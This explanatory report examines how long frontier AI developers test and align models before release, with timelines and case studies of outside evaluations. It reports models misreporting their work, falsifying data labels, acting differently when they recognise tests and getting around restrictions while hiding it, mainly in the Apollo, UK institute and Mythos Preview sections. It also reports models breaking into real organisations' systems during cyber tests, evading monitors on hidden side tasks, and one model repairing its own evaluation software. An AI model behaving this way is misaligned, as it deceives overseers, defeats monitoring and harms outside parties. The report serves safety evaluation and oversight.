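# How long alignment work should last before a frontier AI model is released

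## What happens between training a model and releasing it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Before releasing such a model to the public, its developer spends weeks or months correcting its behaviour, testing it and adding safeguards. Part of this effort is alignment work, which is training and testing meant to make the model act as its developer intends, including when it works unsupervised. Developers differ widely in how long they take, and there is no agreed rule for how long they should.

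### The stages

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, the developer turns that model into an assistant. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic says it aimed to make the assistant's behaviour match "Claude's constitution", the company's written statement of the values it wants the model to have. Paid workers helped by choosing between answers and by trying to provoke bad ones.

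OpenAI's models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes in this grading and in the pretraining data. Some alignment work therefore happens before there is a nearly finished model to test.

During a training run, the developer saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers also make variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do if its protections failed. Anthropic's published results come from the final checkpoint unless it states otherwise, though its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview also covers some behaviour of earlier checkpoints.

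Testing starts during training. Some developers run quick automated tests throughout, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers. A sudden jump in scores is a reason to test more thoroughly and sooner. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what conditions must be met before they train, use or release a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set out when or how often to test, typically during training and before and after deployment.

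Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most of its staff could use them as coding agents. From this point the model is doing real work, often with access to the company's code, while the developer is still changing it.

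External evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models, get access at around this stage or later. Anthropic gave several of them, including government bodies, access to Mythos Preview and used their results in its risk assessment. External evaluators do not always test the version that is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions that outside testers worked on different iterations of the model, using versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

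Someone then decides whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which the people who run the tests are separate from the person who makes this decision. That person has the authority to refuse the release and is formally responsible for any remaining risk. At Anthropic, an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judges how a new model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

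Developers can release a model in stages. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying users got it over the next few days. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, but still published a system card for it.

### Changing the model, testing it and guarding it

Three kinds of work share these weeks, and a developer can do a great deal of one and little of another.

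One kind of work is further training to change how the model behaves. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing measures the model without changing it. Some tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when pushed to its limits, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others measure alignment, meaning how the model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's guide covers capability tests but not alignment tests.

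Safeguards are protections around the model, including classifiers (separate systems that screen requests and answers for misuse), limits on who gets access, and monitors that halt an agent when it oversteps. The same model can be released with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

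Alignment work consists of changing the model's behaviour and testing whether the change worked. A company could spend three months before a release on capability tests and misuse classifiers and do almost no alignment work. The total time between training and release therefore doesn't show how much alignment work the company did.

Good safeguards can hide a fault in the model underneath. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the evaluation group SecureBio, describes an example found in the weeks before OpenAI launched the model. In one task, an agent must slip a dangerous genetic sequence past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first variant SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. With the full production safeguards on, the system refused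 every time, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the fault. SecureBio reported it to OpenAI, which sent an updated variant that refused 100% of requests with the classifiers still off. SecureBio thought the fault mattered because users can sometimes jailbreak their way past a classifier and because developers switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

OpenAI likewise says that the monitors it runs on Astra "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". It also runs many of its safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is acceptable.

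In practice, the three kinds of work form a loop. When a test reveals a fault, the developer retrains the model or adjusts a safeguard, and someone has to test again. OpenAI's account of safety for models that work on long tasks describes how the company paused the internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents. Its engineers built new tests from the failures they had seen, worked on the model's alignment, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions rather than judging each action alone. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a smaller example in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that release's system card. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and moved the threshold at which they refuse high-risk requests.

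Test results are weaker evidence of alignment when developers also use them to guide training and decide when to stop. Discussing one developer's system card, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the company ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to steer training. The unstated rule seemed to be to continue until enough of the tests passed and then release. Because this process selects for passing, any model it produces will pass most of the tests, whether it is aligned or has only learned to do well on those particular tests.

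Developers can partly remedy this by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests with an attacking model whose output it had never used for training. It also found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, its behaviour in real use improved too. This finding is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own account and covers only failures that somebody had already noticed.

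### When the clock starts

Someone who asks how long a company spent on a model before releasing it can get several honest answers, because the count can start at several points. Suppose a developer publishes these dates for an invented model:

| Date | Event | Days until release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Pretraining ends | 70 |
| 23 March | First checkpoint complete enough to test | 49 |
| 30 March | Staff start using the model | 42 |
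| 20 April | An external evaluator gets access | 21 |
| 4 May | The developer saves the final checkpoint | 7 |
| 11 May | Public release | 0 |

The company could count ten weeks from the end of pretraining to release, while a critic could count one week from the final checkpoint. It would be just as defensible to count seven weeks from the first testable checkpoint or three weeks from the evaluator's first access.

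Each figure measures something different. The 70 days include post-training that improves the model's performance and has little to do with safety. A developer may also build several releases on one pretrained model, so the count from pretraining grows with every release, regardless of how much work went into the latest one. The 49 days cover the whole cycle of testing and correction. Outsiders could have had at most 21 days, and for the first 14 the evaluator was working on an older version than the one the public received. No one could test the released version until the last 7 days. From here on, "pre-release period" means the time from the first version complete enough to test until public release, as in the 49-day count. Where a source counts from another point, the text states that point.

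Even when the starting date is clear, a count of days can mislead. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access times, miclchen cautions that an evaluator who got access seven days before a launch did not necessarily have seven days to evaluate. Setup takes time, and evaluators have to deliver their findings before launch day if the findings are to affect the decision. Calendar time also includes pauses. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. It used the time to secure its training systems and strengthen alignment training, so the pause was partly safety work, but an outsider who knew only the start and end dates could not distinguish it from two weeks of inactivity.

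The end of the period can be as unclear as the start. If the hypothetical developer had let twenty selected companies use the model from 4 May, some people would call that the release, which would reduce every figure in the table by a week.

### Ways of deciding when to stop

A developer can decide how long the period should be in three broad ways. It can wait a fixed minimum number of days, whatever the tests show. It can wait until the model meets exit criteria, which are conditions written down in advance. Or it can release the model early to a few users, learn from what happens, and widen access if little goes wrong.

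The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting a fixed time. In a passage miclchen quotes, it describes a period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Actual releases tend to combine approaches. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release until it judged the safeguards strong enough, then gave a limited group access to the model before everyone else.

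Makers of ordinary software have faced the same decision for decades, and two engineering traditions developed to address it. Software reliability engineering, which dates from the early 1970s, applies statistics to the failures that testers find. Testers run a program, log when each failure occurs, and fix the causes. If they find 20 failures in the first 50 hours and 5 in the next 50, the program is probably becoming more reliable, and a statistical model fitted to the record can estimate how often it will still fail in use. Testing stops when the estimate falls below a target set beforehand, which serves as a numerical exit criterion.

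Site reliability engineering began at Google in 2003 as a way to run large online services. Its practitioners assume that some faults will survive any amount of testing, so they try to limit the damage. They release a new version to a small share of users first (a canary), keep the old version ready so they can return to it (a rollback), and pause new releases once a service has used up its allowance of failure (its error budget). This approach is closest to the third answer, releasing early to a few users.

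Both traditions rest on assumptions that may not hold for frontier models. Reliability statistics assume that a program behaves in testing as it will in use, but a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Mowshowitz notes from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this, known as evaluation awareness, than GPT-6 Astra had. Google's methods assume that early failures are small and that engineers can undo them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that an AI deployment the developer can quickly modify helps with risks that build up gradually, but much less with severe harm that comes without warning.

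## How long AI companies have taken, model by model

Most developers do not say how long their pre-release periods last. They and their testers publish scattered facts, such as the month a training run ended, the day an evaluator got access or the number of days a test took. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is one of the few models whose developer said how long its own pre-release work took.

### GPT-4

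OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The company says it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. "Training" here evidently means pretraining, because OpenAI says in a later explainer that it spent six months before the release "iterating on post-training".

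OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. They tried to provoke harmful behaviour from early versions of GPT-4 and from versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and to choose which automatic tests to build. In part of the retraining, GPT-4 itself sorted answers according to written rules, and training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. OpenAI reports that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, though it calls its safeguards limited and sometimes brittle.

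The company says it ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, the month of its release. It had already tested several similar versions, so its staff knew roughly what to expect. Still, it spent most of the seven months on versions that the public never used.

The six months of post-training are also an imprecise measure of time spent on alignment. Post-training made GPT-4 more useful as well as safer, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of a set of prompts. OpenAI had also begun some safety work before August 2022 by testing earlier checkpoints.

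Besides faults in the model, one reason OpenAI gives for taking six months is its worry that the release would push competitors to hurry and cut corners. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI released the model anyway, describing the decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use. Someone else weighing the same considerations could have chosen a date a month earlier or later. A few weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) acknowledged that it might sometimes need to take longer than six months.

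### Published figures since GPT-4

Most later figures measure only how long an outside tester had the model. miclchen compiled many of them using research by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, followed by spot checks and corrections. The entries for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) and Opus 4.6 agree with the models' system cards. Rows in the table below that rely only on miclchen's list deserve more caution.

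Among the testers in the table, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Apollo Research is an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Model | Release | What starts the count | Length | Who tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Pretraining ends, August 2022 | About 7 months | OpenAI and more than 50 outside experts | OpenAI |
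| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside access to a checkpoint | "A number of weeks" | Google's external testing groups | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside access, early March | About 2½ months to release | Outside experts | miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Outside access, 28 August and 3 September | 12 and 6 days of testing | METR | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Start of testing | Mostly one week | METR | miclchen |
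| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Outside access | 7 days | METR | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Start of testing | 15 days or 3 weeks | METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Outside access, 10 July | 4 weeks to release, 3 of them testing | METR | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Outside access, 22 September | 7 days to release | UK AI Security Institute | miclchen |
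| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Outside access, 4 November | 2 weeks | METR | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Start of testing, 13 November | 8 days | UK AI Security Institute | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Start of testing | 3 working days; one week | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | First wide internal use, 24 February | 42 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
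| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Start of testing, 2 April | 8 days | SecureBio | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Start of testing | 3 days | Apollo Research | OpenAI |

Only the rows for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview count from a step in the developer's own work. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and gave the model to a small group of partners on 7 April. Those 42 days are the closest figure in the table to a pre-release period as defined earlier. They are a minimum, because Anthropic must have had a testable version before the review. They aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's seven months, which are counted from the end of pretraining.

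The other rows are easier to compare. Outside experts had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release, as miclchen inferred from the dates, and they kept testing it until late June, about six weeks after the release. For models released since then, the outside tests with a stated length took between three days and three weeks, most often about one week. METR had longer with o3 and GPT-5 in 2025 than with o1 in 2024, so the windows did not shrink steadily.

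The longest of these later windows included no test of alignment. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release and studied whether the model, or a modestly improved version of it, had dangerous capabilities. SecureBio spent its eight days with GPT-5.5 on biology. CAISI used its week with Claude Opus 4.6 to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks, with hundreds of automated challenges and sessions in which specialists worked alongside the model. In the two most recent cases with figures, testers had less time to study how the model behaves. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, and Apollo had three days with Astra.

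Sources can report different lengths for the same test. For one test of o3 and o4-mini, miclchen quotes 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR's report. METR may have counted preparation or write-up time that OpenAI left out.

### The report that testing had shrunk from months to days

In April 2025, shortly before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarizes the report at greater length. The newspaper's sources, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, said they had been given six months to test GPT-4 but less than a week for o3. One person testing o3 said that testing had been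 more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the change "reckless". The sources attributed the rush to competition and complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Comparing six months with under a week probably overstates the difference, because the six months covered the whole effort on GPT-4 and the "days" were the time particular testers had with a later model. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, so some testers evidently had much more time than others. The eight sources were also describing their own experience, and people outside a company see little of the testing it runs itself.

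OpenAI had also changed to methods that take less calendar time. For GPT-4.5, released six weeks before the article, it reused sets of difficult prompts from earlier campaigns instead of having people attack the model afresh, reasoning that models still did badly on them. On one set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers only 51% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. Reusing old attacks is quick and makes it possible to compare models, but it mainly finds kinds of weaknesses that are already known.

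According to TechBriefly, testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, which supports the critics. Of the later outside testing periods in the table, only GPT-4o's is known to have lasted that long. A tester who now knows what to look for could find the same capability in an afternoon, so the two months don't show how long a repeat search would take. They are better evidence of how long it takes to find capabilities that nobody has seen before, which are also the ones most likely to come with a new and more powerful model.

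### Why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than that, according to miclchen.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. This evaluation awareness made the finding weaker evidence. Apollo judged that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's system card includes this explanation in a statement that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. According to the statement, the testing should not count as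 evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo had time to run its existing experiments but not to invent better ones. It found no fault that it thought worth reporting, and in its statement it does not mention asking Anthropic for more time. It also doesn't predict that a few more weeks would have been enough, because nobody knows how long it takes to build a test that such a model can't recognise.

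The UK AI Security Institute got further in three working days, partly because it could draw on its earlier audits of Claude models. It placed Opus 4.6 in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the others. But when shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. The institute warned that this complicated its results, and that a model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident of not being caught. The three days produced useful comparisons between models but could not settle the question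 that had stopped Apollo.

Anthropic could also approach the problem by suppressing the patterns inside the model that appear when it recognises a test, then repeating its behavioural tests. It released Opus 4.6 ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint, based on its own work and the government bodies' results.

The same difficulty arose with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. In one task, a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. But OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Citing this awareness and the limited time, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour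 were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, but not to show that it would act the same way outside that test.

The UK institute's tests of Astra left another question open. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks. Its follow-up experiments were still running when OpenAI described the results in the system card. The institute also ran short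 of time to test how easily monitors could catch Astra misbehaving, and did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

### Testing time and the pace of releases

A week of testing is a larger share of the schedule when releases come quickly. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.5 after 56 days and Opus 4.6 after another 73. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5, about 14% of the gap before that release. It had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 4% of the next gap, and CAISI had a week, or about 10%. OpenAI released Astra 69 days after METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Apollo had three days with Astra, about 4% of that time.

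If Anthropic had given an outside tester a nearly finished Opus 4.5 four weeks before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, that would have used half of the 56-day gap. Anthropic would then have had the other 28 days to finish the model and correct its faults, if it worked on one model at a time.

However, companies work on more than one model at a time. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff only 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so it must have been training the new model while preparing Opus 4.6 for release. A company with enough people and computing power can release a model every two months and still spend four months on each, so frequent releases do not prove that any single model was rushed.

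Outside testers are less able to overlap their work on successive models. The UK institute examined Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 by early February, and it tested OpenAI's models as well. When an old test stops working because a new model can identify it as a test, the staff who could build a better one may already be busy with the next release. This is an inference from the dates, but it fits Apollo's account of Opus 4.6, in which Apollo was short of time to develop experiments.

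Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use that work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was low, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because some of the evidence behind it came through the same software. The company also warned that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand when schedules are tight.

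### What the dates leave out

The biggest gap in the public information is how long the developer's own work took. OpenAI describes an initial period of restricted internal use for Astra without giving its length. It also says it built several alignment tests after Astra finished training, so some time passed before the release, but outsiders can't tell how much. A developer could close most of this gap by publishing five dates for each model: the end of pretraining, the first checkpoint complete enough to test, the first internal use, the first outside access, and the day it saved the version it released.

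Dates would still leave out testing done during training. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, repeated them on early post-trained checkpoints, and ran a final round on the launched model. METR's seven days don't reflect any of this testing. METR thought that testing only a fully trained model supports limited assurances about safety, and that stronger ones might require testing during development. A company that tests throughout training could justify a shorter period at the end if it published enough for others to check.

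The number of days is also a poor measure of effort. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, meaning jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. That search would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s and about three on 10,000. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 automated auditors at once, gathered their findings, chose 20 new lines of inquiry and repeated the cycle about fifty times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. A team of people would need months to do the same work by hand. Even with automation, people still need time to read the findings, decide what they mean and correct the model.

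Testing also continues after release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept looking for weaknesses in its safeguards during the preview. When it described the models' wider release, it said that this testing was continuing in deployment. If two companies ran the same series of tests but one released its model halfway through, that company would have the shorter pre-release period.

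Testers' access varies in quality as much as in length. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint, some of OpenAI's internal results and help interpreting them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, another version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. A week with this second kind of access is worth far more than a week with the first. Testers also need to see the final product to confirm that faults have been fixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after only six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix in its own tests, but the institute was unable to verify the final configuration with a second test.

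Finally, miclchen listed only models for which somebody had disclosed a duration, and warned that they may not represent the industry. Nearly all the rows above concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show how long developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, take before a release. Developers also review some of the information before it is published. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication.

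## Testing before internal use as well as before public release

Whoever sets a pre-release period has to decide whether it delays public release, internal deployment, or only the use of the model to build its successor. If it delays only public release, the developer's staff can still use the model, and they often do so for weeks beforehand, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) also considers stopping the developer from training later checkpoints until the period ends, but rejects this, partly because developers would respond by setting aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

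### How a model can do harm before its release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, criticises safety policies that concentrate on public release, such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys because they mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it while it is still inside the company.

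Someone could steal the weights and use the model without any of the developer's safeguards, and tests before release do little to prevent this. Employees could misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself could also pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

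METR points out that a company can end the danger of misuse by switching a model off, but the danger of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Delaying internal use therefore does not reduce the risk of theft, which depends on security. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities and avoid building models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for monitoring inside the company and more public disclosure, and it still considered tests before release necessary.

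Much of this was a prediction in early 2025, but by April 2026 Anthropic was treating the third danger as a practical problem. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The company examined six ways such a model could cause later harm, including doing deliberately poor safety research, planting backdoors in code and corrupting the training data of future models. The model had enough access to attempt most of the actions involved, so Anthropic could not dismiss any of the six on the ground that the model couldn't do it. The company still judged the overall risk very low. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this level of rigour would not be good enough for much more capable models.

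Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the known or situation-dependent forms of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. If that is right, delaying only the public release for alignment work leaves the more dangerous use unrestricted.

Tests themselves can also cause harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were unreleased, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the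 test and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. A review before internal use would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing. A developer that tests earlier has to contain the tests as carefully as it would contain the model in use.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the best-documented check before internal use in February 2026, for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, the company kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code and gave access only to a small group of testers. Until then, staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools that let a model act with little supervision. Anthropic added the check because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that the company wanted some assurance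 that a misaligned version would not act against it from inside its own systems.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, then a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They also gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and reviewed its recent behaviour during reinforcement learning.

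The team also measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down. The team checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. In one test, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

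The team also found warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes misrepresented its work by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before wide internal use began on 24 February.

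Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours it eventually saw in the model. These emerged only when staff used the model for real work under monitoring. Early versions occasionally acted recklessly to finish a task, including by getting around restrictions, and in rare cases appeared to hide what they had done. The company said it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

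Anthropic gives three reasons for the failure. First, the automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a great many transcripts to see one. Anthropic put concealment at fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so even 10,000 realistic test sessions would probably have contained no example. Second, the model met a narrower range of situations because only a few people had access to it. Third, the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

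A longer window would help most with the third problem and somewhat with the first, since testers could collect more transcripts. It would help much less with the second, because ten days of simulated sessions with the same small group could still miss what hundreds of employees would run into during ordinary work. Anthropic plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier checkpoint and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. Both changes would make the testing more informative without lengthening it.

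The review was still worth doing because it took one day and could have stopped a model that readily tried to steal its own weights. Anthropic described it as a coarse check on the most acute risks and said it would repeat the review for future models.

Anthropic then changed the model's training several times in response to what it saw in internal use, and it saw no comparably severe misbehaviour in the final version. This complicates the case for keeping staff away from a model until testing is complete. Monitored internal use was risky, but it was also the most informative test Anthropic had. If the company had banned all internal use before release, its partners might have been the first to encounter these faults.

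### Later practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

The August Risk Report has a section on the review before internal deployment, so this review seems to have become a regular part of Anthropic's procedure. Monitoring of internal use also continued to find problems that earlier tests had not removed, and Anthropic reports that these included rare misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as very low. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The change in wording is small, but the higher rating makes a check before internal use more valuable than it was for Mythos Preview.

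OpenAI's procedure for Astra included an extra period of restricted use between its alignment tests and wide internal access. This can supply some of the long, realistic sessions that Anthropic's review lacked, while exposing fewer people and systems if the model misbehaves. It doesn't fully solve the problem of variety, because the group is still small. Widening access in several steps would help, if somebody studies the records from each step before allowing the next.

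### The gap between internal and public models

The more capable a company's internal models are than its public ones, the less a rule about public release covers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to evidence about this gap. The report has a chart comparing public models with internal checkpoints. METR dated each checkpoint by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

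Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses this chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal and best public models from late February to late September 2026. On average, the internal model was about five points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The gap was 5.4 points after accounting for a period in which Anthropic had rolled back Fable.

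How much time a five-point gap represents depends on how fast the models are improving. At one point a month, the public would be five months behind, and at two points a month it would be two and a half months behind. If progress doubles in speed and the delay before release stays the same, the public falls twice as far behind in capability.

METR's estimates suggest that AI has been helping Anthropic improve its models faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises these estimates. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders have limited ability to check these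 figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help competitors.

The finding matters for the pre-release period because a model can affect its successor before any customer has seen it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

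OpenAI has had a similar gap. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent, Codex, as saying that Astra was probably OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage" before general release. He said staff became so much more productive that the company brought some of its plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, posted two days after Astra's release, when he had a product to promote. It still shows how much a developer can gain from a model during the official pre-release period.

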